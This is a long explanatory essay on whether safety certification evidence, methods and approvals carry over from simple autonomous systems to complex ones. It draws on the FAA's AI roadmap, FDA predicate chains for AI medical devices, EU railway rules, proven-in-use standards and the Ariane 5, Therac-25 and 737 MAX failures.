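# Extending Safety Audits and Certification from Simple Autonomous Systems to Complex Ones

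## What incremental certification is and what it assumes

In incremental certification, a regulator first approves autonomous machines that are simple or can do little harm, then uses what it learns from them to approve more complex or riskier ones. The clearest official statement of the idea comes from aviation, where regulators must decide how to handle software that learned its task from data.

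Suppose a company trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote, to spot other aircraft in camera images. The company installs it on a small drone that inspects power lines. The regulator tests and approves the drone, then monitors it through two years of flights without a collision. A manufacturer then asks to put the same network on an airliner, where it would steer the aircraft away from other traffic. The regulator has to decide how much of the evidence from the drone counts towards approving the network on the airliner.

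### The terms

The regulator's approval of the drone is a certification, a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets set requirements for a stated use, here the inspection of power lines. Assurance is all the work and evidence that justify confidence in a system's safety. Here it includes the simulator runs, the test flights and the checks on the training images. This definition of assurance is close to the one in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States.

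An audit is narrower than certification. Someone who did not build the system examines it, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. For example, an outside engineer might check that the drone company logs every near miss. When a company examines its own work, the audit is internal. Audit findings can be used in certification, but they have no legal force unless a law or a regulator gives them some.

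A safety case is the argument that connects the evidence to the conclusion. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* requires the argument to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". For the drone, the argument might be that the network spots light aircraft at one kilometre in daylight, the drone needs 600 metres to get out of the way, and the operator grounds it at dusk, so the risk of collision is acceptable. Test results would have to support each step.

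That argument holds only in daylight. Daylight is part of the drone's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work. The term comes from road vehicles. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from a driving automation standard and lists geography, time of day and traffic as example conditions. A driverless shuttle's ODD might be one campus road, in dry weather, below 20 kilometres an hour. Under guidance from the University of York, the developer demonstrates that a vehicle is safe inside its ODD, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough inside its ODD, the developer may have to narrow the ODD.

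A general-purpose system is an AI system that people can use for many tasks its developer did not list. For example, a large language model with access to other software can draft a maintenance report and order spare parts, though its developer specified neither task.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA wrote its roadmap because the aviation industry had no accepted method for showing that a learned function is safe. An advisory committee had recommended a roadmap in 2022, and Trung Pham, the agency's chief adviser on AI, led the work. The FAA first released it in August 2024, according to Pham's slides for the committee, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024). Two of the roadmap's seven principles make up the policy of incremental certification.

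The FAA proposes an "incremental approach", in which it learns from individual projects how to assure the safety of AI. It says that the types of evidence needed are "not predetermined", and that applications differ so much that a single guideline for all of them might not be workable. A company brings a particular product to the agency, and the two sides use an issue paper, a document for that project alone, to work out what the company has to show. When they have settled the criteria, the FAA records them as special conditions that can inform later projects. After several projects of the same kind, it generalises from them in a position paper on that kind of use (it planned at least one for early 2026). Advisory circulars, its general guidance to industry, would follow at a date it left open.

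Pham told Adams in *I'm Here to Learn* that specific projects come before policy. He hoped to extend the understanding gained from aircraft software projects to other fields, such as pilot training. Wes Ryan, a Northrop Grumman engineer who spent 20 years at the FAA certifying new technology, described the same approach at an industry panel covered in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025). According to Ryan, the agency wants companies to "help teach the regulator through incremental certification".

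The other principle is to use the "safety continuum", the range of risk that society will accept from different kinds of flying. People expect the highest level of safety from scheduled passenger flights and tolerate more risk from experimental aircraft and drones. The FAA considers small uncrewed aircraft ideal for gaining early experience because they can make their first flight without the assurance an airline would need. It also argues that demanding too much assurance for these lower-level projects would make them too expensive to carry out, and the agency would lose the chance to learn from them.

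The FAA combines the continuum with an existing aviation scale. Every function on an aircraft gets a design assurance level (DAL), a grade from E to A for how rigorously its makers must develop it, based on the harm a failure could cause. The FAA plans to begin with functions whose failure would be minor and move up the levels as experience accumulates. The starting level also depends on the aircraft. The FAA thinks level D may be appropriate on a small drone, even for a system that could cause loss of control. On an airliner, engineers would normally class loss of control as catastrophic, which requires level A.

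Incremental certification can move from drones to passenger aircraft or from trivial functions to critical ones, and experience with either progression leaves something out. The network on the hypothetical drone steers an aircraft, but under light requirements. Collins Aerospace, which makes avionics, started with a modest function instead. Its first learned component for certification calculates the best cruising altitude, and Kyle Ford of Collins told the panel Evans covered that the aim was to test the certification path itself. A regulator who had handled both projects would know something about learned control and about taking a learned function through the official process, but would still not have assured learned control to level A, as the airliner manufacturer wants.

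The FAA knows about this gap. Its roadmap lists scaling from low-criticality advisory systems to safety-critical ones as research still to be done, and in 2024 the agency thought methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible within three to five years. Existing methods stop around the middle of the criticality scale. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the American and European standards bodies for the field, presented a draft standard whose first issue goes no higher than level C. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), developers have shown that certain learned functions are compatible with conventional assurance up to level C, but above that level the standard methods are insufficient and AI needs its own frameworks.

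If that is right, it weakens the argument from experience. Experience at level D is a good guide to level C if level C requires more of the same kind of proof, but a much poorer guide to a level that requires a different kind. The FAA could fairly reply that the alternative is worse, since someone would then have to write the rules for level A without having seen a single learned function through certification. Starting at the lower levels can therefore be sensible even if it never produces the kind of proof that level A requires.

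### What has changed since 2024

The FAA calls the roadmap a living document but does not seem to have issued a second version by early October 2026. Its page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, updated on 28 September 2026, lists no drafts. This is weak evidence, because the FAA could have released the position papers due early in the year another way. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence, though the work behind it ended in September 2024.

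A related FAA policy gives some idea of how slowly experience turns into rules. The agency has been writing a safety continuum for electric aircraft that take off vertically and fly on wings, with target levels of safety for each kind. The Air Current reported that the FAA had postponed the final version from the end of 2025 to mid-2026 to include lessons from certification projects already under way. The incremental approach prescribes learning from projects in this way, but it also means that the companies in those projects design their aircraft before they know the final targets.

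The preference for going slowly has outlasted the administration that issued the roadmap. According to AVweb's *Duffy*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised in September 2026 that AI in air traffic control would be "a slow roll into the airspace" and would at first only give information to controllers. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* likewise predicts that manufacturers will seek approval for narrow applications and expand from there.

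### One audit framework for every sector

The FAA's policy moves upwards within one industry. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposes a single framework of independent audit that would also reach across industries. It would cover highly automated systems on which lives or livelihoods depend, including self-driving cars, medical devices and automated trading. The group behind the proposal included engineers, lawyers, insurers and a former chairman of the US board that investigates transport accidents.

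The framework proposed by Falco and colleagues has three parts. First, before a system goes into use, its developer assesses the risks to the public and lists the measures against them. Second, the system keeps an audit trail while it runs, much like the flight recorder that lets investigators reconstruct a plane crash. The trail should record near misses as well as accidents. Third, the system must follow the laws of the place and sector in which it operates. For example, a robot that helps elderly people at home may fall under both a city's privacy rules and health regulation. A national oversight board for each sector would settle doubtful cases.

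An outside auditor would check all this against rules with only two outcomes, compliant or non-compliant. Falco and colleagues see three ways to make companies submit to audits. Insurers could refuse to cover companies without one, courts could treat the audit as part of the care a company owes the public, and government agencies could require it or reward it with tax benefits. The model is financial accounting, where the American securities regulator required listed companies to adopt a common set of principles within 18 months of their introduction in 1973.

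The comparison with accounting only partly fits. An accountant can examine a bakery and a shipping line with much the same rules because both keep their books in money, but safety has no such common unit. A rule with two outcomes also requires somebody to know already what to demand, and according to the FAA, nobody yet knows that for learned functions in aircraft. Falco and colleagues similarly concede that no "building code" of minimum specifications for highly automated systems existed when they wrote, and that their own framework would need testing on working systems.

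Falco and colleagues write that each sector must decide which of its systems need the three principles and tailor the principles to its own dangers. A medical device's recorder, for example, has to store every keypress with the time and the sensor readings, while a trading system already logs its trades but may need to add how the machine reached each decision. The researchers also warn that, because the systems are so complex and varied, lessons from one may not always directly help with another, though they think analyzing many of them together could improve later designs. Even within a single system, they write, every change requires new tests.

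Subject to those reservations, the sectors share an outline: assess the risks, keep records and obey the local rules. This is useful because an industry with no tradition of accident investigation would at least learn that it needs one. But each sector must still work out which risks to assess and what to record. An auditor who has examined a dozen trading systems has learned how to organise an audit, but very little about the risks that autonomous vehicles pose to pedestrians. The same limit applies to later proposals to audit the companies that develop general-purpose AI, rather than individual systems.

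### Evidence, method and approval

The claim that experience with one system "carries over" to another can mean three things, each with its own assumption.

They may mean that the evidence carries over. In the invented case, the manufacturer would offer the drone's two years of flights as evidence that the airliner will avoid collisions. This assumes that the two systems and their operating conditions are alike in every respect that affects the result. The network is the same, which helps, but the airliner closes on other traffic several times faster, passes through cloud that the drone never entered, and has its camera behind a windscreen. The drone's record contains no information about the effects of these differences, however long it grows. If the manufacturer retrains the network on images from airliners, the network is no longer the same either, which is why the FAA wants safety assurance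 for each new version of a learned system.

They may instead mean that the regulator reuses the method, running the same kinds of test by the same criteria on fresh data from the airliner. This doesn't require anything about the drone's own safety to hold for the airliner. It assumes that the method would expose the faults that matter in the new system, including faults rare enough to have been tolerable in the old one. If the drone passed every test and then flew without trouble, the tests may have been good, or the drone may have had such an easy job in empty airspace that it would have flown without trouble after poor tests too. A regulator therefore learns more about its method from a project in which the tests caught a dangerous fault, or missed one that came to light later. This is a problem for a policy of starting where little can go wrong, because such projects are less likely to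 provide that evidence.

The third thing that might carry over is the approval. The regulator would accept the network on the airliner because it is already certified on the drone. This assumes the network was certified against requirements that also cover the new use, which is plainly false for the airliner. The FAA does not allow such a transfer anyway, because an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must go through certification again before it can incorporate AI. Transferring an approval makes more sense when the design and its use stay the same and only the authority changes. Pham lists mutual acceptance of design approvals with EASA, the FAA's European counterpart, and others as one of the FAA's goals.

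On this reading, the FAA's policy is more modest than the phrase "incremental certification" suggests. The agency says that experience with low-risk systems can inform its assurance methods for other applications. It does not say that a drone's flight hours count towards an airliner's certification, or that one certificate should lead to the next. Falco and colleagues also propose transferring a method, in their case across sectors, but they limit how much of it carries over. Neither source supports the much stronger claim that a company's years of approvals on simple machines are a reason to trust its complicated one.

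### What makes a system complex

"Complex" is as vague as "carries over". A system can be harder to certify than its predecessor in several ways, and they do not all undermine the same kind of transfer.

The system's surroundings may vary more. A drone that moves from farmland to a city encounters cranes, glass towers and other drones, even if its software hasn't changed. The old certification method may well still work if someone extends the tests to the new conditions. The old evidence is more doubtful, because it was collected over farmland.

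A system may also have more functions. An engineer at Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, told the panel in Evans that the company uses machine learning for three functions in its autonomous flight software: satellite-free navigation, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Three functions make three pairs that could interfere with each other. Ten would make 45, not counting faults that occur only when three functions go wrong together. Testing each function alone, however thoroughly, will not find these interactions, so the method has to change when functions are added.

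Learned behaviour makes certification harder because engineers cannot trace a trained network back to written requirements as they can conventional software. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it is in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. An inspector can at least be sure that a fixed network in service is the same one she tested. If the network keeps learning, the evidence from testing starts to go out of date as soon as it enters service. In 2024 the FAA expected the assurance of such systems to remain a research problem for more than three years.

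A general-purpose system has no fixed purpose, which is a more fundamental problem than any of the above. FAA rules require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function. A language model that takes on whatever its users think of has no complete list of intended functions to test, and no natural ODD. Duffy, in the remarks that AVweb reported, distinguished the tools for air traffic control from the general-purpose models that have caused wider alarm. The more closely aviation's methods depend on a narrow, stated function, the less reason success with those tools gives us to expect the methods to work for general-purpose models.

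Finally, the consequences of failure may be more serious. The FAA's ladder rises with these consequences, not with complexity. In the invented case, the network is equally complicated on the drone and on the airliner, but the airliner puts more people at risk, so the regulator should demand more proof. A cheap drone can carry software that nobody fully understands, while the failure of a valve with one moving part can bring down an airliner. Starting with simple systems is therefore a different policy from starting with low-risk systems, and a regulator that has followed one for years cannot assume that it has also followed the other.

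## Relying on similarity to an approved system

Engineers usually alter an approved train, aircraft or medical device rather than start from nothing, and they argue that the result is similar enough to the original that some of the earlier safety work still applies. A manufacturer that wants credit on an airliner for a network approved on a drone is making a new version of this argument. Several bodies of law and industry standards already govern such arguments, and they differ in what the applicant has to show, who judges the case, and what happens when the similarity no longer holds.

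### Reference systems on the railway

The EU's railway rule, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), as amended in 2015, is the most explicit. Under it, a railway company that wants to fit a new electronic controller to its level crossings carries out the risk assessment itself. It first decides whether the change is significant, based on the worst credible result of a failure, how novel and complex the change is, how easily the company could monitor or reverse it, and how many earlier changes it judged insignificant. If the change is significant, the company lists everything that could foreseeably go wrong, such as a barrier that lifts before the train has passed.

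For each hazard, the company can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the controller with a similar system already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. An independent assessor checks the work but is not allowed to tell the company which method to use.

A company that chooses comparison judges the new system against a reference system that has already been accepted. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, and it must still qualify for approval in the country concerned, so a design that remains in use only because it predates the current rules doesn't count. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and physical environment must be similar to those of the new system. For the crossing controller, the reference might be an older model that drives the same barriers and signals on lines with similar train speeds, road traffic and weather. If the older controller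 meets all these conditions, the company may treat the risks it covers as acceptable without calculating them. The company can also take safety requirements for the new controller from the older one's safety analyses or records.

If trains on the new line run much faster, the company has to show that its controller is still at least as safe as the old one. It can do this using another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit estimate. If it can't show this, it must add safety measures for the higher speed, perhaps a longer warning time, but the application can still go ahead.

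The company keeps most of the power to decide. The assessor may belong to the same organisation, provided the assessor is independent and competent. The company can reject parts of the assessor's report if it explains why in writing, and the company itself signs the final declaration that the risks are under control. A national safety authority can demand further checks only if it demonstrates a substantial safety risk.

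The regulation allows evidence to be reused under similar conditions, but it is stricter about transferring an approval. A second assessor has to accept the first one's report only if the system will work under the *same* functional, operational and environmental conditions and the first assessment used equivalent criteria for acceptable risk.

This approach is weak because the regulation doesn't define "similar" and none of its conditions concerns how a system works inside. A camera with a trained neural network could detect stranded cars at the same crossings, through the same connections, as a radar with hand-written logic. The company itself would have to recognise the training as a relevant difference. But *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022), from the EU's railway agency (ERA), states that whoever introduces or modifies a part must still show that it is safely designed and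 compatible with the parts around it, however minor the change.

### Changes to an approved aircraft

In aviation, much of the argument is about which year's rules apply. When a manufacturer brings out a new aircraft, the FAA certifies the design against the requirements in force at the time and issues a type certificate. If the manufacturer wants to fit larger engines twenty years later, the old requirements will usually be cheaper to meet than the current ones.

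The American rule is *Designation of applicable regulations*, described here as it stood in August 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. By default, the change and every area of the aircraft it affects must meet the requirements in force on the day the manufacturer applies. The manufacturer may use older requirements if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant. It may also use them for parts the change doesn't affect, or where the newer requirement would be impractical or wouldn't materially improve safety. The rule is less strict for most small aircraft.

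A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification are no longer valid. The FAA decides whether a change is significant, and must consider it together with all relevant earlier changes. If existing requirements don't adequately cover a novel feature, the FAA adds special conditions, as it does for learned functions. If the change is so extensive that the design needs a substantially complete investigation, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate, according to CustomsMobile's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a copy of the relevant regulation.

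The FAA tightened the rule in 2000 because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to old ones, a trend it described in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. In a 2013 notice under the same title, the agency recalled that those changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original products. But it also said that the rule's purpose was to evaluate each change and its effects, without certifying the whole product again. The FAA's 2016 guidance follows a process harmonised with those of the European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities.

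The clause about assumptions could be the most useful part of this rule for autonomous systems. If a drone's collision-avoidance network was approved on the assumption that other traffic closes at less than 100 metres per second, faster traffic should prompt another review. But the clause works only if somebody wrote that assumption down, and engineers are least likely to write down the assumptions they take for granted.

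### Substantial equivalence for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further in letting one product rely on its similarity to another. Under section 510(k) of the law on medical devices, a company chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and shows that its own device is "substantially equivalent". ComplianceOnline's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains that the simplest way to qualify is to have the same intended use and technological characteristics as the predicate. A device with different technology can still qualify, but the company must submit data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. The device must also not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness", according to the text of the regulation in FindLaw's *FDA action on a premarket notification*.

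The company may not sell the device until it receives an FDA order declaring the device equivalent (LegalFix, *FDA action on a premarket notification*). If the FDA finds that the device isn't equivalent, the company can look for a better predicate or take a slower route. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk usually goes through the De Novo process, which creates a new category. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to prove safety and effectiveness with evidence about the device itself.

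A successful 510(k) application results in an order of equivalence. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), this order doesn't denote official approval, and a company that implies that it does is misbranding its product. The industry therefore calls it "clearance".

A predicate also has to meet much weaker requirements than a railway reference system. The FDA's rule excludes a predicate that the agency has removed from the market or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated, but it doesn't require a record of safe use. The regulation in the eCFR also allows a predicate that itself came through 510(k), so companies can build a chain in which device C relies on device B, and B on device A, without anyone comparing C with A.

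### Chains of equivalence among AI devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices held 1,247 entries in December 2025, about 94% of them cleared through 510(k), according to *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026). In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. The AI's task also changed frequently along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology.

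The pattern has persisted. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers all 168 such devices authorized in 2024. Their 510(k) clearances relied on 141 different primary predicates, 50 of which had no AI. All but four of the 141 had themselves gone through 510(k), so most of the new devices were cleared for their similarity to a device that had itself been cleared for its similarity to an earlier one.

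A comparison with a device that contains no AI can still make sense. Suppose a radiologist uses a program to measure tumours by hand, and a new version draws the outline automatically. Both have the same intended use, and the company can check the automatic measurements against the manual ones. But the new version may draw a bad outline when a patient's anatomy was rare in the training images. The old program could not fail this way, so its record can't be used to estimate how often the new one will. Whether this raises a "different question" of safety is a matter of judgment, and for dozens of devices the FDA has evidently decided that it doesn't, or that the company's data answered the question.

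In some chains of predicates, the medical task changes. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk et al., 2024, preprint) traces the predicates of 98 devices that help radiologists find or diagnose disease. The FDA authorized OsteoDetect, a program for finding bone fractures, through the De Novo process in 2018. Transpara, which looks for breast lesions on mammograms, was later cleared by comparison with OsteoDetect, and then became the most common predicate for other breast-lesion detectors. In another chain, the maker of a program that detects air around a collapsed lung claimed it was equivalent to a fracture detector. A third chain runs from an ultrasound device for breast lesions to one for coronary artery disease.

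These mismatches occurred among 25 devices that diagnose disease or combine detection with diagnosis. Youssef and colleagues reported none among the other 73, which detect lung nodules or move urgent scans up the queue. Companies with mismatched predicates still submit data on their own devices, and those data may be good. But a missed cancer and a missed fracture do different kinds of harm, and the two conditions are not equally common in the people scanned, so it is hard to say what it means for a cancer detector to be "as safe as" a fracture detector. In such a case, the safety argument depends almost entirely on the new evidence, and the predicate adds little beyond a legal category.

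Outsiders can't easily check that evidence. More than half of the 98 devices had no public account of how the company determined the correct answers it tested the software against, and Youssef and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for only 13.

Recall data give only a rough idea of the consequences. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for company type and some other factors.

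Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. The gap shrank after they adjusted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily.

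Neither research group compared devices with AI predicates to devices without them, and nearly all AI devices go through 510(k), which leaves few from other pathways for comparison. The recalls are therefore a reason to require clinical testing of the new device, but they can't show whether long or mismatched predicate chains cause harm. Muehlematter and colleagues noted that only a few recalls up to then might have affected the AI itself.

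### Approving future changes in advance

A rule based on comparison is also hard to apply to a device that uses machine learning, because its maker may want to retrain it several times a year. If every new version needed its own 510(k) application, patients would be using an old version while the FDA reviewed its replacement. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers. In the plan, the company describes its future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them along with the device.

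Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan must describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, the maker of a hypothetical program that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new hospitals and extend it to a second brand of scanner. The plan would specify how many new scans the company must collect, which specialists will label them, and the lowest detection rate at which it may release an update. The impact assessment might address the risk that the program gets better at reading scans from the new scanner but worse at reading those from the old one.

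If the retrained version passes, the company can release it without a new application. Extending the program to detect tumours as well would fall outside the plan, so the company would have to go back to the FDA. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that companies can include a plan in an application under any of the three routes to market, including premarket approval for high-risk devices.

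A plan like this extends an approval to versions that don't exist yet, but in one respect it is stricter than a chain of predicates. The FDA sees the whole range of permitted changes at once, and the company must commit to a test before it knows the result. American law also requires a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a later version updated under the plan, so these updates don't lengthen the chain.

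The safety of each update then depends on the test used to check it. If the company checks every update against the same thousand scans, it will gradually select versions that happen to do well on those scans, and the results will overstate how well the device works. Fresh test data would prevent this but cost more. The FAA's stricter policy on new versions in aircraft is safer, but it also gives a manufacturer less reason to improve a mediocre network. Medical device companies have been slow to use change control plans. Of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, 28 had one.

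### Components proven in use

The rules so far deal with whole products or changes to them, but a proven-in-use argument usually concerns a component. For example, an engineer might want to use a valve controller's years of operation in chemical plants as evidence that it is fit for a safety function elsewhere.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts a component's operating record as evidence only if it comes from an identical system used under identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). The company that wants to use the component makes the argument, and an independent assessor judges it. If the version or the conditions differ, the company has to justify the component by one of the standard's other routes, such as an examination of how it was designed and tested.

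The 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, also has a proven-in-use clause. The manufacturer must describe the component and its earlier use, show that the new use is the same or very similar, and analyse every change made since the record of use began. If a change could affect safety, the manufacturer must develop and test the affected part in the ordinary way. For a component in the most safety-critical grade, the standard requires at least 1.2 billion hours of use without a relevant incident, which a million cars driven for an hour a day would take more than three years to accumulate. A reviewer independent of the project checks the argument, but no public authority has to approve it.

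Salako and colleagues consider it reasonable to object that the IEC rule is too harsh, since ten years of good operation still provide some information after a small change to a controller. They write that small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so. It is hard to determine how much less relevant it is.

For software, even the initial claim of similarity is hard to establish. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out that a manufacturer's experience with similar control systems in different industries may not be comparable. They see the same form of argument in 510(k) and in the French railway requirement that a changed system be "globally at least equivalent" in safety. Both rely on a claim that the new system is no worse than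 the old one, and probability theory is needed to work out how much reliability that claim can support.

### Three reused designs that failed

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to the unit that measures the rocket's movement. Its software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers had left this conversion unprotected against overflow, to save processing time and because they believed the value could never get that large.

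They were right about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer processed the diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The routine wasn't needed after lift-off on Ariane 5. It kept running because this had made it easier to restart a late countdown on Ariane 4.

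The assumption that the velocity value would fit into 16 bits had held before, but it failed on the new trajectory. The board concluded that a ground test feeding the unit simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault, but nobody had run one. The unit's specification did not include the new trajectory, and the engineers left the real unit out of their full flight simulations partly because they regarded it as already qualified.

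The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces parts of the machine's software to earlier machines, including the Therac-20, which had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to stop a dangerous beam. The Therac-25's designers left out much of this hardware and relied on software instead.

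In one accident, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within a few seconds. The software registered only part of the correction. The machine fired a beam at X-ray strength without the equipment in place to spread and weaken it. Physicists later found the same fault in the Therac-20, where it had blown fuses and puzzled the staff, but the hardware had prevented any overdose.

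Everyone had been able to assume that a software error would not reach the patient, because the hardware interlocks would stop the beam. The software's good record had depended on those interlocks, so removing them made the assumption unsafe. The designers needed a hazard analysis that included software errors and identified, for each interlock they removed, what would now catch the fault. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis left out residual software errors. Someone could also have run the old software with the old interlocks disconnected, or investigated the blown fuses.

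Salako and colleagues give an example of a good reason for believing that a new system is no worse than its predecessor: the designers add an independent safety monitor and take nothing away. Taking a monitor away removes that reason, even if the code stays the same.

In the third case, Boeing expanded a function during development. It designed the 737 MAX as a change to an aircraft first certified in 1967. The new aircraft's larger engines affected how it handled at steep angles, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS originally acted only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre. It needed signals for both acceleration and the angle of the wings to the airflow, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. The company raised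 the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the need for the acceleration signal. A single faulty angle sensor could then trigger MCAS repeatedly. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

The earlier safety reasoning assumed that MCAS would rarely act, that it would do little if it acted wrongly, and that pilots would quickly recognise and counter any malfunction. The extension undermined all three assumptions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unintended movement of the tail in a simulator, but hadn't simulated the sensor failure that would cause one. That failure also sets off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, which the pilots in both accidents had to deal with at the same time. Simulating the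 faulty sensor with the enlarged MCAS and ordinary airline crews could have shown that the assumed reaction was unrealistic.

An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, also examined the certification in 2019. It found that as MCAS changed, Boeing hadn't updated some of the documents it gave the FAA. It recommended revising the changed product rule so that regulators would evaluate how each change affects the whole aircraft, including the crew.

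A rule that directs attention to the changed part would have helped with MCAS if everyone had known how much MCAS had changed. It would have helped less with the other two, where the fault was in software carried over from the previous model. The railway rule requires a comparison of operating conditions, but it would have helped with Ariane 5 only if somebody had thought to compare the two rockets' horizontal velocities. The rockets otherwise looked very similar, since both launched satellites from the same site.

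### The case for using old approvals

These routes remain in use despite their failures because the alternative is expensive and has its own dangers. A company that uses a railway reference system may limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference is relevant and listing the deviations from it. That leaves its engineers more time for what is new. According to *CSM RA Summary of essentials* (2020), a set of slides on the railway rule, the official application guides give preference to standards and reference systems.

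The median AI medical device cleared through 510(k) in 2024 took 151 days to review, compared with 372 days through De Novo. This difference overstates the time saved by using 510(k), since De Novo devices are by definition new kinds of device and should take longer to review. Still, a hospital waiting for a small improvement to a familiar scanner has good reason to prefer the shorter route.

The stronger argument is about safety. A design with twenty years of service has been through conditions that no test team would have thought of, and its makers have corrected many of the faults that appeared. Replacing it with a new design loses some of those corrections and introduces new mistakes. If every modification meant certifying the whole aircraft to the latest standard, manufacturers would also have a reason to postpone them, including those that make old aircraft safer. These reasons support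 the FAA's exception for newer requirements that would not materially improve safety.

This argument holds for the parts of a design that stay the same and keep doing the same job. It doesn't justify assuming that they will, and the applicant has a financial interest in assuming it. Boeing, for example, wanted the MAX to be similar enough to earlier 737s that airlines wouldn't have to give their pilots simulator training before they flew it. A regulator could reasonably let a company reuse the old evidence if someone with no stake in the outcome lists the differences. None of the rules described here requires quite that much, although the FAA does make its own finding on whether a change is significant.

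The similarity argument is also harder to make for a retrained network. An aircraft with new engines still has its old doors, so the doors' safety record still applies. Retraining can change every parameter in a network at once, so an engineer may not be able to identify any part that is unchanged.

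## Comparing operating conditions and safety measures

A system can become more dangerous without any change to its design if its owner uses it in more demanding conditions. Ariane 4's software was adequate until it was reused on Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory. The EU railway rule requires a company to compare its operating conditions with those of the reference system, but doesn't explain how. The standards for automated road vehicles come closer to providing a procedure, most of which would suit other machines.

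Suppose a company has run a driverless shuttle for two years in a dry inland town and wants to run it, with the same software, in a rainy port city. An assessor would first list the conditions the shuttle can handle, then estimate the conditions it will face in the port city, and finally check whether the measures that protected people in the town will also work there.

### Writing down the permitted conditions

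The usual model for an ODD is ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), an international standard mainly for vehicles that drive themselves only under limited conditions. *PAS 1883:2020* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification that informed the ISO standard, sorted conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is everything fixed, such as junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include the weather, and dynamic elements are the vehicle itself and other traffic. The current edition, *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard.

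Under each heading, the developer sets measurable limits. The shuttle's ODD might allow roads with a 30 km/h limit, rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour and visibility of at least 100 metres. Limits can depend on each other. In Khastgir's example, a car may drive at 70 mph when it is dry but only 40 mph in rain. A developer who permits a broad category has to cope with everything in it, so if the ODD lists "rain" without a limit, the shuttle must be able to handle cloudbursts.

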